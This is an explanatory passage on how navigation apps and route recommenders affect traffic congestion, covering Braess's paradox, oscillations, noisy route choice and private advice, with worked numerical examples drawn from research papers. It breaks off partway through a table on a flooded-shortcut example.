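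Bianchin and Pasqualetti nevertheless proved that traffic can oscillate forever on two identical highways. Let r be the share of arriving drivers sent to the first highway, z the number of extra cars on the second, and λ the rate at which cars arrive. When both highways are so congested that cars leave them at a fixed maximum rate, the equations are:

- z changes at the rate (1 − 2r)λ
- r changes at the rate r(1 − r)z

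When the highways become equally congested, z is zero and r stops changing, but by then r is far from one half. The app is still sending most new arrivals to the highway that used to be emptier, so that highway becomes the more congested one. The advice reverses only gradually, and the same thing then happens in the other direction. The proof relies on a quantity that stays constant as traffic moves, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. The paper prints this quantity with a sign error, and the correct expression is ½z² − λ ln(r(1 − r)). When the highways are flowing freely, cars leave a fuller road at a higher rate, which damps the swings, and traffic settles.

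In this model, the app always has current traffic data, but that data is a poor guide to the journey ahead because traffic will change on the way. The delay that causes the swings therefore arises on the roads, not from slow reporting.

The evidence from real roads is much more limited. In *Routing Apps May Cause Oscillatory Congestions in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti examined sensor data from the westbound SR-60 and I-10 freeways in the Los Angeles area for Friday 6 March 2020. Congestion alternated between the two freeways, and their estimated travel times usually differed when traffic was heavy. Their model produced similar swings. But the data cover only one day on two roads, and the share of drivers choosing each freeway came from the model rather than from measurements. The sensors could not detect who was using an app, and accidents or bursts of demand could also have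 moved congestion between the freeways, so the data are consistent with swings caused by apps but do not establish that apps caused them.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose controlling how quickly drivers react, for instance by changing how often apps update their suggestions. In their example, drivers do not react while travel times are at or below their equilibrium values, and react faster the further times rise above them. In a simulated network of seven roads, traffic oscillated when the reaction rate was constant and settled when it followed this rule. An app using the rule would need to know the equilibrium travel times in advance, which is difficult when demand changes from day to day. Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that traffic settles under this remedy, but their proof assumes that more cars leave a road as it becomes slower. It therefore does not cover the saturated highways in their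 own two-road example, where the number of cars leaving is already at its maximum.

Slower reactions also may not always help. In *Stability Analysis of Transportation Networks with Multiscale Driver Decisions* (2011), Como, Savla and colleagues proved that traffic ends up near a Wardrop equilibrium if drivers revise their route preferences rarely enough. In their simulations, traffic converged at every update rate they tried, over a ten-thousandfold range. The modelled drivers chose partly at random and responded to local conditions along the way, which may explain why even fast updates caused no swings. But in *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2024), Bianchin and Pasqualetti found that traffic may fail to settle when drivers adjust either too quickly or too slowly.

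They also found that it may fail to settle when delays do not rise steeply enough with traffic, whereas in Fischer and Vöcking's model the risk comes from delays that rise too steeply. The lag also differs between the two models, because in Fischer and Vöcking's, traffic responds instantly to new choices and only the information is late. An app designer would therefore need to know whether old reports or slow-moving queues were causing the swings before choosing how fast the advice should change.

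## How do travel times change as more people follow a fastest-route recommender?

On a network prone to Braess's paradox, the average travel time first falls and then rises as more drivers follow a fastest-route recommender. Followers have shorter trips than other drivers at every level of adoption, so drivers still have a reason to start using the recommender after the average begins to rise. On two parallel roads, wider adoption mostly reduces travel times by spreading traffic more evenly, but it can increase them if the faster road reaches capacity.

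The effect also depends on how drivers who don't follow the recommender choose their routes. They may not know the quickest route, or they may stick to old habits, learn from their own trips or copy other drivers.

### Adoption on the 4,000-driver network

Suppose the 4,000 drivers on the Braess network at first know only the two old routes, and a fraction α of them then install an app whose map includes the shortcut. The shortcut is always the quickest route, so the app sends every follower along it, while the other drivers split evenly between the old routes. The shortcut share p therefore equals α, and by the earlier formulas followers take 40 + 40α minutes and other drivers take 65 + 20α minutes.

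| Adoption share (α) | Followers' minutes | Other drivers' minutes | Average minutes | Followers' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 25 |
| 1/8 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 22.5 |
| 1/4 | 50 | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 15 |
| 5/8 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 12.5 |
| almost 1 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 5 |

The average journey is therefore shortest when 12.5% of drivers follow the app, but this saves only 19 seconds on average. Above 25%, the average journey is longer than it would be without the app. Drivers who don't follow the app lose time as soon as others start to, because followers crowd the narrow roads that everyone uses. Above 62.5%, even followers take longer than the 65 minutes they took before anyone had the app.

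The average travel time stops falling and starts to rise because each new follower delays other drivers. A driver who joins leaves a wide road for a second narrow one, which saves that driver 25 − 20α minutes. It also delays each of the 2,000(1 + α) drivers on that narrow road by a hundredth of a minute, which adds up to 20(1 + α) minutes. The first follower saves 25 minutes and delays the others by a total of 20 minutes. At 12.5% adoption, the saving and the total delay are both 22.5 minutes. The last driver to join saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40 minutes.

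The best adoption share depends on how many people are driving. With N drivers, where N is between 2,250 and 4,500, the same calculation gives a best share of 4,500/N − 1, which is one half for 3,000 drivers. With fewer drivers than this range, the average travel time is lowest when everyone follows the app, and with more it is lowest when nobody does. If the share of drivers following the app stays constant, the app could therefore shorten the average journey at midday and lengthen it in the rush hour.

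### Why low adoption does not last

Followers are always at least 5 minutes quicker than other drivers, so every driver without the app has a reason to install it. Adoption should rise towards 100%, and the average journey time towards 80 minutes, unless something limits who can join.

Herding instead gives drivers a reason to stop following the recommender. In the two-road game, drivers who follow a public tip take longer than other drivers. Those who noticed this would stop using the tip, and the crowd would shrink. Low adoption can therefore sustain itself when the harm comes from herding, but not when it comes from Braess's paradox.

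Charging for the app could keep adoption low on the Braess network. If the app cost as much as drivers would pay to save 22.5 minutes, adoption would settle at 12.5%, because the app would be worth its price only up to that level. This would minimise average driving time. But other drivers would drive for 67.5 minutes, while followers would drive for 45 minutes and pay a fee worth another 22.5. Everyone would be 2.5 minutes worse off than before the shortcut opened, unless the fee revenue was returned to drivers.

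### When learning about a road hurts the people who learn

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) develops a general theory of drivers who know different roads. Each group of drivers has an information set, the roads its members know, and can use only routes made up entirely of those roads.

Acemoglu and colleagues define an information constrained Wardrop equilibrium, in which every driver takes the quickest route they know. Drivers in the same group therefore have the same travel time, but travel times may differ between groups. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists and that, if there are several, each road takes the same time in all of them.

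Informational Braess' Paradox occurs when one group of drivers learns of more roads, other groups' knowledge stays the same, and the first group's travel time increases as a result. The classic paradox is the special case in which all drivers belong to one group and learn of a new road.

In the 4,000-driver network, if a share α of drivers learn of the shortcut at once, their journey changes from 65 minutes to 40 + 40α minutes. They are worse off if they make up more than 62.5% of all drivers. If they make up half, they each save 5 minutes, so the informational paradox doesn't occur, even though the average journey across all drivers is 2.5 minutes longer. The paradox's definition doesn't count harm to other drivers, which Acemoglu and colleagues name as a question for further research.

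They also give an example on a network where the classic paradox is impossible. Drivers can take a direct road to their destination or go through a midpoint. Two roads, P and Q, lead to the midpoint, and two others, R and S, lead on from it. When x units of traffic use a road, its cost is:

- x/2 on P
- x + 3/4 on Q
- 4x/3 on R
- 2 on S, whatever the traffic
- x on the direct road

One group, with 3.25 units of traffic, knows Q, R and the direct road. Another, with 1 unit, knows P, S and the direct road.

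1. At first, the larger group sends 0.75 units through Q and R and 2.5 along the direct road. The smaller group uses P and S. Every trip costs 2.5.
2. The larger group then learns of P, which is cheaper than Q. Its members abandon Q, and 1.5 units of its traffic now go through P and R.
3. The extra traffic makes P more expensive, and the smaller group moves to the direct road.
4. The direct road now carries 2.75 units instead of 2.5, and every trip costs 2.75.

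Both groups are 10% worse off because the larger one learned of a better road. Before that, ignorance had kept the two groups on different roads on both sides of the midpoint. Telling everyone about every road would not help, because all the routes now have a travel time of 2.75 and nobody would have a reason to switch.

### Which networks are immune

The classic paradox cannot occur on series-parallel networks, but ruling out the informational paradox requires a stricter condition. Acemoglu and colleagues call a network "linearly independent" if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. They prove that the informational paradox cannot occur if the network is linearly independent or consists of linearly independent parts joined end to end. On any other network, it occurs for some combinations of delays, traffic and information sets.

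| Network | Classic paradox possible? | Informational paradox possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Two parallel roads | no | no |
| Two pairs of parallel roads, joined end to end | no | no |
| The same two pairs, with a direct road alongside | no | yes |
| Braess network | yes | yes |

The network in the third row is the one with roads P, Q, R and S. The route through P and R has no road of its own, because other routes also use P and R. Without the direct road, the network would split at the midpoint into two pairs of parallel roads, each linearly independent. The direct road bypasses the midpoint, so the network cannot be split there.

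The proof that a linearly independent network is immune starts by supposing that a group learned of new roads and its journey became longer.

1. Any group whose journey became longer must previously have used only routes that are now slower. If one of its old routes were no slower, its members could still take that route and would have lost nothing.
2. Any group whose journey did not become longer must now be using only routes that are no slower than before.
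3. The slower routes therefore carry no more traffic in total than they did before.
4. If the routes are parallel roads, at least one of the slower roads must then carry no more traffic than before. But such a road cannot have become slower, which is a contradiction.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the last step from parallel roads to all linearly independent networks.

They also consider a more specific case, in which one group knows only some of the roads and then learns the rest, while everyone else knows all of them from the start. The new information cannot harm that group on any series-parallel network, where the classic paradox is also impossible. The extra risk on these networks therefore arises when groups still know different roads after one of them learns more.

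Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice because few real road networks would meet their condition for immunity. This is reasonable, but a network that fails the condition may still have delays that never cause the paradox. The paper leaves open how likely harmful combinations of delays are and whether anyone can detect the paradox on real roads.

Differences in which roads drivers know do not raise the limit on the overall loss. With linear delays, the average travel time is still at most 4/3 of the best average that drivers could achieve using only the roads they know. But a particular group can lose more. Suppose a tenth of the drivers on Pigou's two roads know only the narrow one. Their trip takes 60 minutes at equilibrium, when everyone uses that road, but would take 30 at the system optimum.

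### Two routes with limited capacity

The theorems that rule out both paradoxes on two parallel roads assume that a road can always accept more cars, however slowly they move. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, studied two routes that can fill up. One is 0.875 km long, with one lane and a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour. The other is 1.35 km long, with two lanes and a capacity of 1,800 vehicles an hour. Vehicles that cannot enter their chosen route wait on an access road.

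A fraction α of drivers use an app that reports current travel times. The rest ignore traffic conditions, and 33% of them take the short route while 67% take the long one. App users choose by a logit rule, under which a quicker route is more likely to be chosen but not certain. If t₁ and t₂ are the current times on the short and long routes, an app user takes the short one with probability

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × e^((t₁ − t₂)/η))

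Compliance, written 1/η, measures how strongly app users react to a difference in travel time. When it is close to zero, they split 33% to 67% like everyone else, and when it is very large, almost all of them take the quicker route. Toso and colleagues measure time in hours, so if one route becomes a minute quicker relative to the other, the odds of choosing it are multiplied by about 1.2 when 1/η is 10 and by about 5.3 when 1/η is 100.

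Toso and colleagues prove that traffic in their model always settles into a steady state, so any harm comes from that state rather than from swings in traffic. With 1,500 vehicles an hour and high compliance, the best adoption share is 27.5%. Above about 29.6%, the two routes take the same time and further adoption has no effect.

In this case, adoption above the best level barely lengthens the average trip. Their formulas give an average trip of 7.01 minutes when nobody uses the app and 6.33 minutes at 27.5% adoption. At full adoption, the average is only about a quarter of a second longer than at the best level.

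With 2,100 vehicles an hour, the result is much worse. Without the app, 693 vehicles an hour choose the short route. As app users join them, the short route reaches its capacity of 900 at about 15% adoption. It still takes only about 7 minutes, compared with 9.6 on the long route, so app users keep choosing it and a queue builds up at the entrance. Toso and colleagues call this "partial demand transfer". According to their formulas, once adoption passes 42%, about 386 of the 2,100 vehicles arriving each hour fail to get in, although the two routes together could carry 2,700 an hour.

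High adoption is harmful here mainly when compliance with the app's recommendations is also high. The queue appeared at about 15% adoption when compliance was high (1/η of 100 or 500), but only when nearly everyone used the app at lower compliance (1/η of 10).

The size of this effect depends on the questionable assumption that app users compare the travel times on the two routes but ignore the wait at the entrance. If the app counted that wait, and the queue delayed only drivers heading for the short route, the queue would stop growing when the wait reached about 2.6 minutes, because the long route would then be just as quick. The result is therefore most relevant to apps that miss queues outside the roads they measure. It is also closer to herding than to Braess's paradox, since a driver facing a longer wait would save time by taking the long route.

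Toso and colleagues repeated the test with 2,100 vehicles an hour in Aimsun, a program that simulates individual vehicles. The short route again filled up as adoption rose, and fewer vehicles got through the entrance. Congestion on the access road levelled off, whereas in the mathematical model it grew without limit, but each run covered only 15 minutes of traffic. At high adoption, total travel time on the two routes fell, because fewer vehicles were using them. Measuring only those routes could therefore make the harm look like an improvement.

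### When other drivers learn from experience

Low adoption limits the harm on the 4,000-driver network only because drivers without the app never discover the shortcut. Commuters who try different routes and remember how long each took would find it on their own.

*The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) simulates a mixture of app users and drivers who rely on experience. Each road is a row of cells, and each cell holds at most one vehicle. A vehicle moves forward only if the next cell is empty, so queues can form and block junctions. The network has Braess's layout, with two roads of 100 cells, two of 500 cells and a new link of 37 cells that joins the two short roads. The 248 vehicles travel repeatedly from start to finish.

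The simulated app counts the vehicles on each road and estimates the travel time from how full the road is. For example, if half of a road's cells are occupied, the app estimates twice the travel time of an empty road. Drivers without the app use their own average times from their last 30 trips. Both groups ignore small differences in travel time, and one choice in ten is random.

Without the new link, the journey at equilibrium takes about 764 time steps. With it, several equilibria are possible, and the journey takes between 895 and 978 steps, or 17% to 28% longer. Bittihn and Schadschneider tested populations in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of drivers used the app. The times on the two main routes lay within this range at every share tested, so the paradox always occurred. One of the old routes had almost no drivers, and about half of all drivers used the new one.

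When all drivers used the app, about half changed route on each trip, whereas most kept to the same route when all drivers relied on experience.

The mixed populations faced only one combination of road length and traffic. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, tested four combinations, with all drivers using the same kind of information. In one, the new link should have made journeys quicker at equilibrium, and it did when drivers relied on experience. When they used the app, traffic swung around the equilibrium, and journeys on the old routes took longer than without the link.

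Bittihn and Schadschneider describe this outcome as similar to Braess's paradox. However, the new link improved the equilibrium, so the harm came from drivers overshooting it. The app's estimates left out waiting times at junctions and became less accurate in dense traffic. A better forecast might have prevented this harm, but would not have helped the 248 drivers in the mixed populations, whose journeys were slower at equilibrium.

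### When other drivers copy the crowd

*Games with Rational and Herding Players* examines Braess's network when some drivers are rational and choose the quickest route, while the rest take the most popular one, however slow. The rational drivers behave like followers of an accurate recommender, so α can stand for their share. The model matches the 4,000-driver network if its congestion coefficient is 8/9, the ratio of the 40 minutes a full narrow road takes to the 45 minutes a wide road takes.

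The shortcut is always the quickest route, so all the rational drivers take it. If the copiers take it too, every journey lasts 80 minutes. But the copiers may instead all take the same old route. Their journey then takes 85 minutes and the rational drivers' journey takes 40 + 40α minutes, where α is the share of drivers who are rational. The average is 85 − 45α + 40α² minutes.

This other outcome is possible only if rational drivers make up no more than half of the total. The paper gives the limit as two-thirds, which appears to be a mistake. The copiers follow the most popular route, so they stay on the old route only if it has at least as many drivers as the shortcut. If more than half of drivers are rational, everyone takes the shortcut and Braess's paradox occurs in full.

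To judge whether the shortcut helps, we also need to know what the same drivers would do without it. If most drivers are copiers, they crowd onto one old route and the rational drivers take the other, so journeys average 85 − 80α + 80α² minutes. If most drivers are rational, traffic splits evenly and every journey takes 65 minutes.

| Share of rational drivers (α) | Average without the shortcut | Average if copiers take the shortcut | Average if copiers take an old route |
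|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 81.2 | 80 | 82.9 |
| 1/4 | 70 | 80 | 76.3 |
| 1/2 | 65 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 3/4 | 65 | 80 | not possible |

In this network, the shortcut reduces the average travel time only if fewer than about 6.7% of drivers are rational and the copiers end up on the shortcut. Even then, it saves at most 5 minutes. The paper finds that at other congestion levels where the classic paradox occurs, the shortcut also helps only when few drivers are rational and someone can steer the rest.

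Copying also increases the incentive to adopt the recommender. Followers are 45 − 40α minutes quicker than the other drivers when those drivers crowd onto one old route, and 25 − 20α minutes quicker when they split evenly. At 25% adoption, switching to the recommender would save a copier 35 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for a driver in the even split.

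## Can randomised choices or randomised advice remove Braess's paradox?

Randomised choices make Braess's paradox milder but do not remove it from the 4,000-driver network. They also slow traffic when the shortcut is useful. Randomised private advice could produce the system optimum, but drivers who know how long each route takes would do better to ignore it. Advice can achieve more when the recommender knows something about the roads that drivers do not.

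### Random choices on the 4,000-driver network

Suppose every driver picks one of the three routes at random, with equal chances. A third of them take the shortcut, so p is 1/3 and the average journey takes 65 − 5/3 + 20/9 = 65.6 minutes, compared with 80 at equilibrium.

The logit rule, which Toso and colleagues used for app users, covers the cases between pure chance and perfect accuracy. Here a driver chooses each route with a probability proportional to e^(−θt), where t is its travel time in minutes and θ plays the part of their compliance. Traffic settles when choices and travel times are consistent with each other:

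1. The shortcut's advantage is 25 − 20p minutes, so a driver is R = e^(θ(25 − 20p)) times as likely to choose it as to choose a particular old route.
2. There are two old routes, so p = R/(R + 2).

Traffic engineers call the solution a stochastic user equilibrium.

| θ (per minute) | Preference for a route 10 minutes quicker | Shortcut share (p) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.33 | 65.6 |
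| 0.05 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.51 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.63 | 69.8 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.77 | 73.1 |
| 0.5 | 148 to 1 | 0.93 | 77.5 |
| no noise | always chosen | 1 | 80 |

Noise therefore saves up to 14.4 minutes, but the shortcut still lengthens the average trip at every noise level. If the shortcut is closed, drivers split evenly between two identical routes and take 65 minutes, however noisy their choices are. When it is open, the average exceeds 65 minutes whenever p, the share of drivers using it, is above 1/4, and p never falls below 1/3. The system optimum, at p = 1/8, is out of reach because logit drivers are never more likely to choose a slower route than a quicker one.

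Drivers also have a reason to stop choosing at random. At θ = 0.1 they take an old route on 37% of trips, and each of those trips takes 12.4 minutes longer than the shortcut, so a driver who always took the shortcut would save an average of about 4.5 minutes a trip. If a navigation app corrected everyone's mistakes, the average journey time would rise from 69.8 minutes to 80.

### How the effect of noise depends on demand

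With only 1,000 drivers, the shortcut is useful, and choosing routes at random makes the average journey longer. If everyone takes the shortcut, the journey takes 20 minutes. If everyone chooses at random, the average is 38.9 minutes, because a third of drivers take the shortcut and spend 13.3 minutes, while the other two-thirds spend 51.7 minutes on the old routes.

| Drivers | Without the shortcut | With it, no noise | With it, θ = 0.1 | With it, random choice |
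|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 21.4 | 38.9 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 99.6 | 110 |

Moderate noise looks like a reasonable compromise in the first four rows. At θ = 0.1, it adds 1.4 minutes to the trip when there are 1,000 drivers and saves about 10 when there are 4,000. With 3,000 drivers, the shortcut makes no difference at equilibrium, but this level of noise makes it beneficial. Between 2,250 and 3,375 drivers, some level of noise produces the system optimum exactly. For 3,000 drivers that level is θ = 0.031, which puts half of them on the shortcut and gives an average travel time of 56.25 minutes.

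With 9,000 drivers, the shortcut does harm only when route choices are noisy. At equilibrium, drivers who compare travel times accurately leave it empty. When their choices are noisy, some drivers still use it and add traffic to both narrow roads.

Yao, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in *Traffic Assignment Paradox Incorporating Congestion and Stochastic Perceived Error Simultaneously*, where they applied the logit rule to a similar Braess network whose new link takes 7.5 units of time. Without noise, the link is harmful when demand is between 500 and 1,500, but with noise this range has no upper limit because some drivers always choose the link.

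At a demand of 1,000, they found that the average journey time rises steadily as choices become more accurate. Their delay functions give an average of 21.4 under random choice and 22.5 at equilibrium, compared with 20 without the link, so here too noise reduces the harm without removing it. At a demand of 420, an intermediate level of noise is best, but it only lowers the average from 15.9 at equilibrium to 15.8. They call it an "information paradox" when more accurate information makes the average journey longer. Zhao, Fu and Wang (2014), in *Braess paradox and robustness of traffic networks under stochastic user equilibrium*, found that Braess's paradox can also occur under the logit rule when the number of trips depends on travel time.

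Noise in drivers' choices can make a new road harmful even without congestion. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Paradox Links Can Improve System Efficiency*, trace this effect to a 1978 paper by Sheffi and Daganzo. Suppose two roads always take 20 minutes each and a city adds a third that always takes 30. At θ = 0.1, about 16% of drivers choose the new road, and the average journey takes 1.6 minutes longer.

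Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether drivers choose slower roads by mistake or because they find them more pleasant. Yao, Cheng and colleagues therefore also calculate an average "perceived" cost, which for the logit rule is −(1/θ) times the logarithm of the sum of e^(−θt) over all routes. This measure counts a driver's liking for a route as a benefit. On the 4,000-driver network, the shortcut raises it from 58.1 to 60.7 minutes at θ = 0.1 but lowers it from 51.1 to 47.0 at θ = 0.05. If choices mostly reflect taste, a shortcut that lengthens the average journey could still leave drivers better off.

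### Why random choice works better against herding

In the two-road game, where each road takes between 20 and 100 minutes, drivers who each toss a fair coin will split almost evenly. With N drivers, the expected average travel time is 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 60.8 for 50 drivers and 60.01 for 4,000. Coin tosses come very close to the system optimum without a central recommender, and no driver can expect to save time by choosing differently.

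Game theorists call this randomising a mixed strategy. At equilibrium, a player mixes only between options that are equally good. Mixing cannot remove an equilibrium loss, and Bittihn and Schadschneider note that Braess's original six-car example still shows the paradox when all the cars use mixed strategies. On the 4,000-driver network, drivers have no equally good routes to mix between, because the shortcut is at least 5 minutes quicker whatever the others do, so random choice helps only as long as drivers keep making mistakes.

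### Private advice that drivers would do better to ignore

A recommender could instead randomise for the drivers, privately sending each one to the shortcut with probability 1/8 and to each old route with probability 7/16 every morning. If everyone complied, traffic would be almost exactly at the system optimum. Differences in journey time would also even out over time, because each driver would take 45 minutes on about one day in eight and 67.5 minutes on the others, an average of 64.7 minutes.

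Every driver would prefer this scheme to the 80-minute equilibrium. But a driver who ignored the advice and took the shortcut every day would average 45 minutes, so the scheme works only if drivers follow the advice even when it gives them a slower route.

Advice is obedient if each recipient does best to follow it, given what the advice reveals and assuming that everyone else follows theirs. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the underlying idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a pattern of choices at random from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if this advice is obedient.

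Such a mediator can be very useful in some games. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) studies a version of the El Farol bar problem in which the bar is unpleasant when empty or full. The penalty for staying home is 1. The penalty for going out is 2 if the bar is empty, 0 if half the town is there, and 2 if everyone is.

At every equilibrium the average cost is 1. A mediator can reduce it to 2/3 by sending nobody on a third of nights and a random half of the town on the rest:

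- People told to go know that the bar will be half full, so going costs them nothing.
- People told to stay home think it equally likely that the bar is empty or half full. Going would cost them 1 on average, the same as staying, so they have no reason to disobey.

### Why obedient advice cannot beat equilibrium on known roads

This trick fails on ordinary roads. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, proved that in a large class of games every correlated equilibrium is just a random mixture of Wardrop equilibria, all with the same costs. For traffic, their theorem applies under these conditions:

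- Each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.
- Everyone knows how each road's delay depends on its traffic.
- No road gets quicker as more drivers use it.
- Each road delays all its users equally, although drivers may have different origins, destinations and available routes.

The theorem generalises a 2009 result by Díaz and colleagues for parallel roads. It also covers a weaker form of obedience, in which drivers decide whether to follow the advice before hearing it.

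With 4,000 drivers, the shortcut is always quickest, so no theorem is needed. The case of 6,000 drivers is more informative, because at equilibrium half of them take the shortcut and every journey takes 90 minutes. Suppose a recommender randomly varies the share p of drivers who take the shortcut from day to day, and splits the other drivers evenly between the two old routes. The shortcut is then 15 − 30p minutes quicker than the old routes, so it is slower when p is above one half. Let m be the average of p and q the average of p².

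1. Drivers sent to the shortcut must not gain by leaving it. Weighted by how many drivers receive this advice, the average of p(15 − 30p) must be at least zero, so q is at most m/2.
2. Drivers sent to the old routes must not gain by switching to the shortcut. The average of (1 − p)(15 − 30p) must be at most zero, so q is at most (3m − 1)/2.
3. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so q is at least m². Step 1 then requires m to be at most 1/2, and step 2 requires it to be at least 1/2.
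4. So m is exactly 1/2 and q is exactly 1/4, which is possible only if p never varies.

The only obedient advice therefore reproduces the equilibrium, although the system optimum would cut the average journey to 75 minutes.

Koessler and colleagues prove the general case using a quantity called the potential, which is the sum of the areas under each road's delay curve up to its current traffic. When delays never fall with traffic, the potential is shaped like a bowl, with the Wardrop equilibria at the bottom. If a recommender's traffic patterns had a higher potential on average, drivers could save time by ignoring the advice and choosing routes at random in the equilibrium proportions, so some drivers would have a reason to disobey.

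The theorem does not apply to the El Farol bar, because the bar improves as the first visitors arrive. It also does not cover groups of drivers who experience different delays on the same road. Koessler and colleagues give an example in which correlated advice is supposed to help such groups, but the example appears to be mistaken. The advice sends a group to an option with a delay of 2 when the alternative has a delay of 1, so the group would not follow it.

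Games with few players are another exception. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) showed that a mediator can improve on equilibrium in congestion games with finitely many players. Koessler and colleagues prove that, in the games their theorem covers, this advantage disappears as each player's share of the traffic becomes negligible. The advantage could therefore matter for a few large delivery fleets, but not for thousands of separate commuters.

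### Steering agents that are still learning

The theorem limits what advice can achieve when drivers respond to it correctly. It does not imply that people ignore advice, and a recommender can shift traffic when its followers make mistakes.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, by Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, uses this. They simulated between 100 and 900 software agents on a Braess network where the journey takes 2 units of time at equilibrium and 1.5 at the system optimum. The agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Here the situation was a signal from the recommender, chosen to make the agents underestimate how good the shortcut was.

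Over 10,000 rounds, this recommender brought traffic closer to the optimum than the agents got it without one, and it worked better when it had more signals to choose from. Random signals gave worse results than no signals. A signal that never changed had no effect, because the agents learned exactly as they would have without it.

This advice is not obedient, because at the optimum an agent could cut its journey from 1.5 units to 1 by switching to the shortcut. The recommender also used each agent's internal estimates, which no navigation app could observe in human drivers. Carissimo and colleagues expect that signals could not steer "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do at least as well as if they had always used the best single route. Consistent with this, Koessler and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, the average travel time for such learners approaches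 the Wardrop level.

### Private advice when only the recommender knows the roads

When drivers do not know the state of the roads, advice that they have an incentive to follow can reduce congestion below its equilibrium level. Economists call the choice of what to reveal, and to whom, information design. In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, a reprint of a 2017 paper), Das, Kamenica and Mirka showed that it can reduce congestion under this uncertainty.

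In *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis analysed two parallel roads: a safe road whose condition is known, and a risky road whose condition only the recommender knows. Suppose the safe road takes 40 minutes plus 40 times the share of drivers on it. The risky road takes 20 minutes on good days and 60 on bad days, plus 40 times its share of drivers in either case. Good and bad days are equally likely.

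| What drivers learn | Share on the risky road (good day, bad day) | Average on good days | Average on bad days | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2, 1/2 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| the risky road's condition | 3/4, 1/4 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| private advice only | 5/8, 3/8 | 48.75 | 68.75 | 58.75 |

Full disclosure doesn't help because drivers overreact to it. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis show that, with linear delays like these, the share of drivers on each road changes twice as much between good and bad days as it would at the system optimum. Other public messages do no better in this example, because all drivers would still have the same expectations. They would settle where both roads had the same expected time, which averages 60 minutes whatever the message.

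The private advice in the last row produces the system optimum, and drivers do best to follow it:

- A driver sent to the risky road knows that this happens more often on good days. The expected journey is 56.25 minutes there and 58.75 on the safe road.
- A driver sent to the safe road infers that the day is probably bad. The expected journey is 61.25 minutes there and 63.75 on the risky road.

Some drivers sent to the risky road on a bad day would have saved 10 minutes by taking the safe road. They obey because they cannot tell whether the day is good or bad. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis find that private advice can achieve the optimum when uncertainty is large relative to the expected difference between the roads. In this example, the roads' average travel times when empty must be within about 5.4 minutes of each other. If the gap were larger, drivers would obey only if the advice sent more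 of them to the better road than is optimal.

### How many drivers should receive the information

In the same two-road example, public information works best when few people receive it. Suppose a share α of drivers learn the risky road's condition and the rest split evenly. Up to α = 1/2, the average journey takes 58.75 + 20(α − 1/4)² minutes. It is shortest when a quarter of drivers know the condition. They all take the better road, which produces the system optimum. When half of all drivers know, the average is back at 60 minutes and they no longer gain any advantage from knowing.

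Private advice keeps the average travel time at 58.75 minutes as long as at least a quarter of drivers follow it. Followers average 55 minutes at α = 1/4, 57.5 at α = 1/2 and 58.75 at full adoption, while other drivers average 60. Following the advice is therefore always worthwhile, although the benefit shrinks as more people join.

*Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (Zhu and Savla, 2020) proves a general version of this result. It considers private policies that fix the share of followers sent to each route for each state of the roads. On any number of parallel roads, the lowest average travel time that obedient policies of this kind can achieve never rises as participation grows. For two roads with linear delays, the same is true when any obedient private policy is allowed.

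Their proof shows that as people join, the recommender can send new followers to the routes they would have taken anyway, and so reproduce any traffic pattern that was possible with fewer followers. This requires knowing the number of followers and revising the policy as that number changes. Zhu and Savla note that under a fixed policy, followers' travel times may increase as more people join.

They also give an example in which public information does real damage. It has two roads and two possible states, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Their delay functions and the private policies they list give these average travel times:

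| Share receiving information | Full public disclosure | Best private advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 1/4 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| 1/2 | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| 3/4 | 23.7 | 21.9 |
| 1 | 23.7 | 21.9 |

In this example, telling everyone the state of the roads is worse than telling nobody. The recommender could reduce the harm by making its public messages vaguer, but when half or more of drivers listen, the best public message here reveals nothing. Zhu and Savla prove that private advice can reproduce the traffic pattern that any public policy creates, so it can always do at least as well as public messages.

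Their theorem about participation covers only parallel roads. They report a similar pattern in simulations of two Braess-shaped networks with uncertain delays, although full disclosure was the best public policy on those networks at every level of participation.

### An uncertain shortcut on the Braess network

Uncertainty can also make it possible to avoid Braess's paradox with advice that drivers have an incentive to follow. Suppose that flooding adds 45 minutes to the shortcut on the 4,000-driver network on half of all days, and only the recommender has information about which days those are. On clear days it privately advises one driver in eight to take the shortcut, and on flooded days it advises nobody to take it.

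| What drivers learn | Average on clear days | Average on flooded days | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the shortcut is flooded | 80 | 65 | 72.5 |
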